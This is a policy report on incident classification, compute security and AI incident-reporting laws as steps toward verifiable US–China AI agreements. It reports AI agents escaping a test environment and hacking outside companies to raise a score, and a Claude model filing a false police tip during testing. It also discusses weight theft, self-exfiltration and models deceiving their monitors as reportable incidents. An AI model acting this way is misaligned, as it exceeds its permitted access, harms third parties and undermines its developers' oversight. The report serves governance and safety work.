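# Incident classification, compute security and training-run reporting as first steps toward verifiable international AI agreements

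## Why small technical steps are proposed before a treaty

Under an international agreement on AI safety, governments would jointly manage the risks of the most capable AI systems. These risks include AI help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and people losing control of the systems. Researchers have proposed many such agreements since 2023, but no government has signed one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals and found several reasons for going beyond national law: the supply chain for AI hardware is global, the harms cross borders, and competing states may neglect safety. Most of the proposals would regulate any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computation, and some would forbid the largest models.

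Several governments and research groups want to start with smaller steps than a treaty. They propose a common way to classify AI incidents (events in which an AI system contributes to harm), common security standards for computing sites and the models stored there, and channels for governments to report incidents and large or unusual training activity. These steps would not restrict what anyone may build. Some supporters see them as preparation for a later agreement, while others would be content to stop there.

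### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In April 2026, the US company Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos, then a frontier model, had found previously unknown flaws in software and would not be released publicly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls that announcement the turning point in the push to restart US–China talks on AI. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, can run the model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI lets anyone download the weights of its Kimi K3, but a rival would have to steal those of Mythos because Anthropic does not share them.

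Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, and the specialised chips that supply it. A training run is one continuous process of training a model on a set of chips. Its size is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. An estimate of the total is the number of chips multiplied by the useful operations each performs per second and the length of the run in seconds. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations per second reach 10^25 FLOP in thirty days. The EU's AI Act uses the same figure to identify models with "systemic risk", as Scholefield and colleagues note. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

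A government that states how many chips one of its data centres holds, say 20,000, has made a declaration. If another government's inspectors go in and count the chips, that is verification, which means checking that a party keeps to an agreement instead of taking its word. A confidence-building measure is a more limited and less demanding step, such as a hotline or advance notice, meant to reduce mistrust or misreading between rivals without restricting what they may build. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other of nuclear accidents and planned missile launches. An article in Lawfare proposes a similar US–China agreement under which each country could tell the other about major training runs.

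### How each measure could serve a later agreement

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP until both know how to control such a model.

They would first need some evidence that the limit is set in the right place, and incidents are the obvious source. But reports from two countries are comparable only if both count the same events. When an AI agent breaks out of a test and hacks an outside company, one reporting system might record a security breach and another a malfunction, while a system that counts only physical harm would record nothing. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests that the two countries begin with the categories of the International AI Safety Report: misuse by nonstate actors, malfunction of advanced systems, and systemic risks. It regards the first as the most promising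 place to start. Classification is also a political matter. In the summer of 2026, Chinese state television called for talks to separate a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and any shared definition would have to distinguish between them.

Theft could also undermine the limit. A group barred by the agreement from training a powerful model might steal an existing one, and a country that had stopped training could lose its lead through a single intrusion. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, says in a 2026 report that well-resourced state-backed attackers can already steal model weights and that AI companies cannot currently prevent it. Part of the appeal of common security standards is that they would address this weakness even if countries never agreed on a limit.

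Inspectors checking the limit need a list of sites, chips and training runs before they can look for discrepancies, and declarations supply that list. Declaring chips and letting others count them is especially useful because, as the arithmetic above shows, the number of chips a party has limits how much training it can do in a given time. But a party can leave things off the list. IFP accepts that technical verification works only if each side is confident that the other has no large unreported data centres, and it gives intelligence agencies the job of finding them.

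Small technical steps are proposed before a treaty largely because verification takes years to prepare, while demand for an agreement could come suddenly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) starts from the premise that states may refuse to restrain themselves if they cannot tell whether others are doing the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), verification is probably feasible for many agreements even at short notice, given political will and some cooperation from the monitored countries, but the vast majority of approaches need years of research first. The paper lists protecting weights against theft among the work that must start early. IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification, and argues that governments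 that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably have to fall back on mass inspections or on shutting data centres down.

### The July 2026 letter

Something close to a sudden demand came in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, the US company OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

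A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public letter that had 1,324 signatures by 2 August (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories reason that their companies could be close to automating AI research, so that AI systems would build their successors. Progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and society may need the option to buy time. But no company or country wants to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

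The letter is a request for the means to slow down, but it leaves open what those means are and whether and when to use them. The individual comments beneath it reflect a range of views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race, while John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter as companies, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), though neither adopted a formal pause.

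### Preparing without committing: the Institute for Progress

IFP wrote its report largely in response to the letter. It found empirical support for the claim that companies are moving toward automated research, since the length of software tasks that models can complete had been doubling roughly every seven months. It found the claims about danger, and about pacing as the remedy, harder to measure but plausible enough to justify preparation. It also objected that "pacing" could mean almost anything, and proposed a narrower version in which governments and companies would specify in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would lead it to move chips and researchers from that work to safety research, stronger public defences or the wider use of existing AI. Progress might still be much faster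 than it is now.

The report then makes 23 recommendations, chosen to cost little or to do some good even if the risks turn out to be small. Most of them concern what the United States would do at home, and none would create a shared classification of incidents or a channel for governments to report incidents to each other. Congress would require companies to report incidents, including those involving models used only inside a company. Government agencies would write guidelines for protecting weights from theft and build a prototype secure computing site. A consortium of government and industry would develop verification technology, partly through a contest in which teams make mock agreements about the use of small chip clusters and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching others who cheat. In its dialogue with China, the United States would work on common guidelines for risky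 research and discuss which verification technologies the two sides might use.

IFP says this last part has "option value" because it keeps an agreement possible later without requiring anyone to promise one now. But the plan is in tension with the report's other recommendations, which include tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and more spying on Chinese AI companies. These are meant to widen the US lead, which IFP estimates at about eight months, to more than two years in the best case. IFP reasons that a larger lead would give the US more time for caution and more leverage in negotiations. Beijing already complains that the controls are an attempt to hold China back, and it has some reason to see an invitation to discuss verification the same way.

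### Exchange without negotiation: the Brookings proposal

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, want technical experts from the US and Chinese governments to meet regularly and share how they test for and reduce a short list of risks. The list might include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Each government would act for its own reasons and tell the other what it had learned, without trading concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the talks, and they warn against using safety discussions to limit what Chinese models can do. The talks might eventually cover red lines, but only after gradual confidence-building had restored a minimum of trust.

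Proponents of small technical steps want to avoid repeating the May 2024 meeting in Geneva, which they see as a failure. The United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into trade grievances. Their model of success is the statement later that year in which Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The two sides negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, and neither made its own policy depend on the other's.

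MacCarthy and Schonander treat small steps as an alternative to a binding treaty, and say the parties should not aim even for shared norms. A statement like the one of 2024 contains nothing an inspector could check. The Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, asked for more from the talks planned for September 2026, including an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns and an agreed definition of the kind of threat that would justify slowing down. It argues that mutual self-interest is enough for these steps, even before the two governments trust each other, because a loss of control would hurt both.

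### Only a verified halt: the MIRI proposal

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, think all of this falls far short. Their draft treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would be led by the US and China. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. By the paper's figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about four times the limit. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence, and the halt could last for decades.

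Scher and colleagues' case against settling for less depends on how quickly a compute limit goes out of date. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year as methods improve. At that rate, what takes 10^25 FLOP now would take about 10^24 in two years. IFP thinks the improvement may be tenfold a year or more, in which case the same drop would take a year at most. Either way, each year of delay leaves inspectors with smaller and more numerous sites to watch. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments must also control who runs it, which is far more intrusive than only controlling who trains the next one. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would forgo useful AI, give up the US lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They consider the alternative worse,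 using a 10% chance of catastrophe as an illustration, but readers who put the chance well below that may disagree.

Even so, their list of immediate steps overlaps heavily with the other groups' lists, and includes hotlines between US and Chinese officials, security standards for AI chips and the sharing of data centre locations. They also sketch a staged path, which they label a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. It begins with joint statements and limited declarations about chips, moves on to confidential yearly disclosures and advance notice of large training runs, and reaches binding limits only after the parties have tested ways to verify them. So they disagree with the other groups mostly about whether the early stages are worth much if the later ones never happen.

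### The Trump administration's objection

The US government objects to the end goal of international AI governance. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told delegates in New Delhi in February (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He argued that rules built around speculative risks protect established companies, shut developing countries out of the AI economy and raise the danger of tyrannical control, and that governance should be local because needs are local. In September, President Trump rejected calls to slow frontier development and gave a competitive reason, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in a post quoted in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026).

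Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a different reason that month, saying the United States cannot pause because China would not. Good verification would partly answer this objection, since it would show whether China had paused, but it would not persuade someone who opposes a pause because they want to win.

The administration has been less absolute in practice than in its speeches. It has set up a nominally voluntary review of new models before release. A State Department official saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some issues, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). In September 2026, the administration agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel fits the official position because it imposes no limits, which is probably why the two governments have made progress only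 on small technical steps.

### What the small steps have to show

The value of a modest measure depends largely on whether it lasts and gets used. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue from the record of US–China military talks on maritime safety that narrow exchanges between rivals can last if meetings are regular and both sides benefit in practical ways. A former US diplomat writing in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* also recommends talks, but notes that China suspended a series of dialogues after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan in 2022, and that channels set up on paper can go unused in a crisis.

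A measure could also last without leading to a verifiable agreement. Hotlines and joint statements are easy to agree on and give leaders something to announce, but they may reduce the pressure on governments to accept anything that others can check. Whether a modest step leads to a verifiable agreement, stalls or becomes a substitute for one depends more on the particular measure than on small steps in general. The main test is whether the measure produces something a later inspector could use, such as a definition both sides apply, a site that thieves cannot enter or a count of chips that someone else has checked.

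## The OECD definition and reporting form for AI incidents

The most developed candidate for a definition that rival governments could share comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Its staff compared more than 30 laws, standards and frameworks and spent over a year discussing drafts with national delegations. Under the definition that Perset and Aranda set out in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

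- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

These headings cover more than their names suggest. Health includes mental health. Hate speech, disinformation and damage to a person's reputation fall under rights, while financial loss and damage to a company's reputation fall under property. Harm can also occur before release, for example when a developer infringes copyright by training a model on protected material. Election interference can go under infrastructure or communities, depending on whether a country treats elections as critical infrastructure, so two governments could correctly file the same event under different headings.

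An event that causes none of these harms but "could plausibly lead" to one is an AI hazard. Hazards include near misses and would include many of the events that worry governments most. If a model gave a tester working instructions for a pathogen and the tester then deleted them, the event would be a hazard at most, because nobody was harmed. Whether an event counts as a hazard depends largely on the word "plausibly", for which Perset and Aranda offer no test. Their definition is also broad, since a hazard can lie in a system's design, training or operating context as well as in the model itself.

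### Grading severity

The OECD sorts actual harm into three levels (incident, serious incident, disaster) and potential harm into two (hazard, serious hazard). A serious incident involves a death; serious harm to health, property, communities or the environment; a serious breach of rights; or a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. A disaster disrupts a community or society so badly that it may be unable to cope using only its own resources.

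None of these boundaries is defined by a number of deaths or a sum of money, whereas the nuclear industry's event scale has measurable criteria. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious. The fixed wording can also give odd results. On a literal reading, a blackout that engineers repair after two days is not irreversible, so it would be a serious incident only if it also killed someone or did serious damage of another kind.

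### The reporting form

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) turned the definitions into a reporting form. They began with 88 possible fields from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal on product recalls, its AI Incidents Monitor (which gathers incidents from news reports) and the independent AI Incident Database. They kept the 10 fields that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 to fill gaps. Seven of the 29 fields are mandatory.

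| Group | Mandatory fields | Optional fields |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | Title; description; how the AI system relates to the incident; who is reporting; supporting material | Date; country; name and version of the system; organisation that developed or deployed it |
| Harm | Severity; type of harm | Amount of harm; whether someone used the system in an unintended or wrongful way |
| People and planet | None | Who was affected; effects on rights; relevant OECD AI principles |
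| Economic context | None | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data | None | Link to the training data |
| Model | None | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction of several AI systems |
| Task | None | Task; level of autonomy |
| Other | None | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; further information |

A reporter can complete every mandatory field without saying when or where the incident happened, or which model was involved. This makes sense for a form that anyone may submit, since members of the public often cannot tell which version of a model caused a problem. But it is a weakness for two governments comparing records, because they could not reliably tell whether two reports described the same event. Perset and colleagues allow national authorities to make more fields mandatory, and a channel between governments would probably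 need to do so. They also urge countries to align their forms before building their own systems, because aligning them later would cost more.

### Databases that also count near misses

Public incident databases use different definitions from the OECD's. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones. The AI Incident Database (AIID) covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository covers sudden events that have become public, take the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and cause or potentially cause harm.

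By October 2025, AIID held 1,200 incidents, drawn from 5,300 reports (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, 2026). AIAAIC holds more than 2,200 incidents (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, 2026). The OECD's monitor lists both incidents and hazards, with separate labels.

Whether a definition covers only actual harm makes a large difference to the totals. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 disclosed events involving AI agents and similar systems, and records a consequence for a real party in 184 of them. These include 92 of the 110 attacks and attempts seen in the wild, but only 2 of the 199 weaknesses that researchers had responsibly disclosed. Counting only actual harm would therefore remove more than 60% of the registry, including nearly all the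 events that gave early warning. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

### Classifying by cause and by harm

Once an event is in a database, annotators can sort it by why it happened or by what it did.

The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy classifies the causes of incidents. An annotator records what the system was for (such as face recognition), what technology it used (such as a transformer network) and what technical failure was responsible (such as biased data), and marks each label as known or potential. The causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository is simpler and covers only whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the act was intentional, and when it happened.

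The harm framework of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. It also separates a harm "event", which has happened, from a harm "issue", which could reasonably happen. MIT's domain taxonomy sorts harms into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The two MIT taxonomies were built from 1,725 risks in 74 earlier frameworks, so both started as lists of what might go wrong and were applied to incidents later.

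AIID hosts the CSET, GMF and MIT schemes side by side, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of them to the full database. Automated labelling may make full coverage possible, since Abraham and colleagues worked with a copy of the database in which a language model had labelled every incident under both MIT taxonomies.

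### Estimating whether a harm is growing

A government cannot tell from an incident database, even a well-labelled one, whether a type of harm is getting worse. The count may rise because AI systems have become more dangerous, because more people use them, or because journalists are paying more attention. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, borrow from epidemiology to separate these explanations.

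The analyst first writes a precise question with four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and over what period. The next step is to estimate the total harm and the total exposure in two successive periods. Direct measurements are best, followed by combinations of indirect figures and then by expert judgement. If experts cannot narrow the plausible range to within a factor of 100, the analyst abstains. Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm per use, and the two trends together give one of four results:

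| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

Mengesha and colleagues' worked example concerns US users who turn to chatbots for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and how often the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. Nobody publishes a full count, so they started from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They estimated from OpenAI's test results that ChatGPT responded badly in about 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They assumed that other companies' chatbots followed the same pattern.

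On these figures, exposure tripled from about 4 million conversations in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Bad responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their rate fell from 60% to about 33%, so the result is "mitigating". When the team simulated the uncertainty in its estimates, "mitigating" received 58.6% of the weight, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. This is fairly weak support for "mitigating". The improvement comes almost entirely from one company's grading of its own models, and the simulation depends on error margins that the team chose by judgement.

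The method does worst on deliberate misuse. It could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not declare their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. This is a problem for US–China talks, since Tsinghua CISS proposes that the two countries begin with misuse by nonstate actors. There is still some demand for the method. Of the 44 practitioners who answered a survey, 80% said they would apply it, but 29 of the 44 had also been interviewed for the project, so the group was probably sympathetic.

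### The Philadelphia police tip

One minor case from 2026 is hard to place in almost all of these schemes. On 18 July, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the tip form, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," it wrote, although the site gave no description of a perpetrator. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

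The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, and they called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic's account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), does not name the police force and describes the impact of this and similar cases as "minimal". Bonifacic (2026), in *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, also found no sign that the tip had diverted police resources.

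The table applies each scheme to these facts.

| Scheme | Most likely result | What is open to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| OECD definition | Hazard | Whether the victim's relatives suffered distress, which would count as harm to health |
| AIID | Incident (near harm) | Whether a tip marked as spam came near to harming anyone |
| AIAAIC | Incident, but only from October | Whether there was any "disruption"; the event was not public before then |
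| CSET | Harm issue | Whether harm was a reasonable expectation |
| GMF | A language model performing web tasks; cause "potential" | Whether the failure lay in the model or its instructions |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Caused by an AI | Whether the act was intentional, and whether a test of a released model counts as deployment |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Misinformation, or failure of an AI system | Which of the two domains fits better |
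| Kumar and colleagues | Safety failure without realised harm | Whether the police time spent tracing the tip is a real consequence |

The most important disagreement is between the OECD and AIID. A government that had promised to report incidents in the OECD's sense could in good faith leave the tip unreported, while one that had adopted AIID's definition would have to report it. The OECD's form also fits the case poorly, because the type of harm is a mandatory field even for a hazard. A reporter would have to name a harm that did not occur, perhaps harm to the public interest.

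The cause is harder to settle. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of such failures into system factors such as training, contextual factors such as the task and the available tools, and cognitive errors such as misunderstanding a request. All three could apply here. Anthropic may have trained the model to be too eager to finish a task, the instructions left a gap, and Claude treated a murder inquiry as a suitable place for an example. Each cause would call for a different remedy. Identifying the cause requires the agent's activity logs and written reasoning. Anthropic holds these in this case, but databases drawn from public information usually lack them.

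### Obstacles to a shared count

No news-based database could have included the tip until Anthropic disclosed it. Mengesha and colleagues warn that such databases capture a fraction of all AI harms and favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. Reporting is also slow, with an average delay of 170 days for the self-driving car incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied. They tried to correct for delay, exposure and media attention with statistical models, but concluded that models alone were inadequate and that expert panels should make the final judgement about whether a type of incident is rare, spreading or under control. Even informal judgements can be reported as research. Four days after an AIID blog post in 2026 called deepfake fraud a default business model, the *Guardian* reported this as the finding of a "study".

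There is also no agreed rule for what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs, or that one model causes in many places at once, is one incident or many. The chatbot study shows how much this choice can affect incident counts. A search of the OECD's monitor for 2025 returned 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles. In AIID, a few entries each summarised a large number of cases, so its 12 matches for the same year represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm.

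Kumar and colleagues do have an explicit counting rule. They merge all reports of the same event, and they count a campaign as one record however many attacks it includes. Applying the rule reduced 602 candidates to 487 records. This prevents double counting but hides scale, because a campaign with ten thousand victims and an attack with one victim each count as one record. The rule would also have to cover disclosures like Anthropic's, which describes four types of behaviour on several websites and could reasonably count as one incident, four or more.

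Categories also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of methods designed before transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Updating the categories solves that problem but breaks comparison with earlier years. The same problem is now arising with AI agents. Kumar and colleagues found that the main databases did not consistently record how autonomous an agent was or which tools it could use, the details that matter most in a case like Philadelphia.

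China presents a different obstacle because it is not an OECD member and has its own grading system. The acknowledgements in the two OECD papers name officials from the United States, India and Japan, among others, but nobody from a Chinese institution. China's Emergency Response Law of 2007 sorts natural disasters, accidents and public health emergencies into four levels, from "general" to "especially major", and the 2017 national plan for cybersecurity incidents uses the same four. The cybersecurity plan grades an event partly by the threat it poses to national security and social stability. The OECD's four kinds of harm include neither, and a threat can be grave before any harm has occurred. In 2025 a revised national emergency plan listed AI risks alongside older dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks, which may in time bring AI events under the same four levels. Officials could draw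 up a table matching Chinese levels to OECD ones, but they would first have to decide where an OECD hazard belongs in a system that does not separate threats from harms.

### Which differences need settling

Sidhu and colleagues think variety is a problem in definitions but not in taxonomies. Taxonomies of cause and of harm serve different purposes, and a database can apply several to the same event. Legal duties, however, depend on definitions, and the legal definitions of a serious incident already differ. If one law requires a company to report an event that another lets it ignore, someone eventually has to reconcile the two.

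A label in a taxonomy can come to serve as a definition. "Serious" is only a label in the OECD's form, but if two governments agreed to notify each other of serious incidents, the word would determine what they had to report. The United States and China would need to agree on whether near misses count, where "serious" begins and when several failures make one event, but they would not need a common theory of why AI systems fail. The OECD has usable wording for near misses but has left the threshold for "serious" to each country, and it has no rule for counting repeated failures. Until governments settle these points, an inspector who found an unreported event in a company's logs could not tell whether the company's government had broken the agreement or read the definition differently.

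## Incident reporting laws in the EU, California and New York, and a test of their triggers

A government can warn another about an AI incident only if it knows about the incident, and often only the developer can see what went wrong. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require companies to report incidents. Each law's definition of an incident is its trigger, the condition that makes an event reportable. The EU has two sets of rules, one for AI systems in sensitive uses and one for the most capable general-purpose models.

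| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Companies that signed the Code | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models with a link to New York |
| To whom | Authority of the country where the incident happened | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
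| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | No special deadline | No special deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| In application | Probably from December 2027 | Since August 2025 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

### The EU's two sets of rules

Article 73 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. Four kinds of incident count as serious: a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. From the day it becomes aware of the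 incident, the provider has two days to report an infrastructure disruption or a breach of EU law that affects people in several countries, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report anything else. The first report may be incomplete.

The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not they act on it. The Commission should therefore learn of serious incidents across all 27 member states.

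Some incidents will be reported under other rules. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that companies in sectors with equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure, would use Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental rights. If an AI failure blacked out a city, the report might go to a cybersecurity regulator and never enter the AI Act's records. The Act required the Commission to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025, but a draft was still open for comment until 7 November, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). The draft is meant to align with the OECD's incident monitor. It also says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes.

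Few companies, if any, have to report incidents under Article 73 yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. The deadlines are now 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so its reporting duty probably starts on those dates too.

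Separate rules for developers of the most capable models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with these rules. *Frontier AI regulations*, a guide by the independent AI model evaluator METR, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed the code's safety chapter.

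The Code, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, has the same deadlines as Article 73 and adds a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, or the escape of a model that copies its own weights. A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require a report. The first report must name the model and describe the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must analyse the root cause and include any related patterns the company has detected, such as data on near misses.

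### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first US state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

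- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

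Besides its numerical thresholds, the catastrophic category requires the model to have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

The developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face fines of up to $1 million for each failure to report. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months.

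SB 53 contains a second, broader definition of a critical safety incident, which also covers theft of weights that results in property damage. It appears only in the chapter on whistleblowers, where it helps determine which employees the law protects. Under the duty to report, theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* copies California's four kinds of incident almost word for word but gives developers only 72 hours to report. The period also begins earlier than in California, once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Large developers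 face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The amendment narrowed New York's law. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 also covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to Willkie (2025). The National Law Review's summary of the Act lists theft or escape of model weights as reportable events, but under the amended text a theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

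Both state laws may also face federal challenges. An executive order that President Trump signed on 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

### Stolen weights with no known harm

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a US company discovers that intruders have copied the weights of its best model. The company has signed the EU's Code and does business in New York. Nobody knows who the intruders are, and there is no known harm.

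Article 73 does not require a report of the theft. The high-risk rules will not yet apply. The stolen files are also not a high-risk system, and the theft has caused none of the four kinds of harm, unless regulators count the loss of the weights as serious harm to property.

Under the Code, the company should report to the AI Office by 6 March. The Code treats access to the weights or their transfer by an unauthorised actor as exfiltration, even if no one is injured. The company could still argue that the theft was a near miss, which by itself requires no report, because the AI Act defines a serious incident by its harm and the Act's definitions prevail where the two conflict. This reading seems strained, since the drafters gave theft of weights its own deadline, but a regulator might have to contest it.

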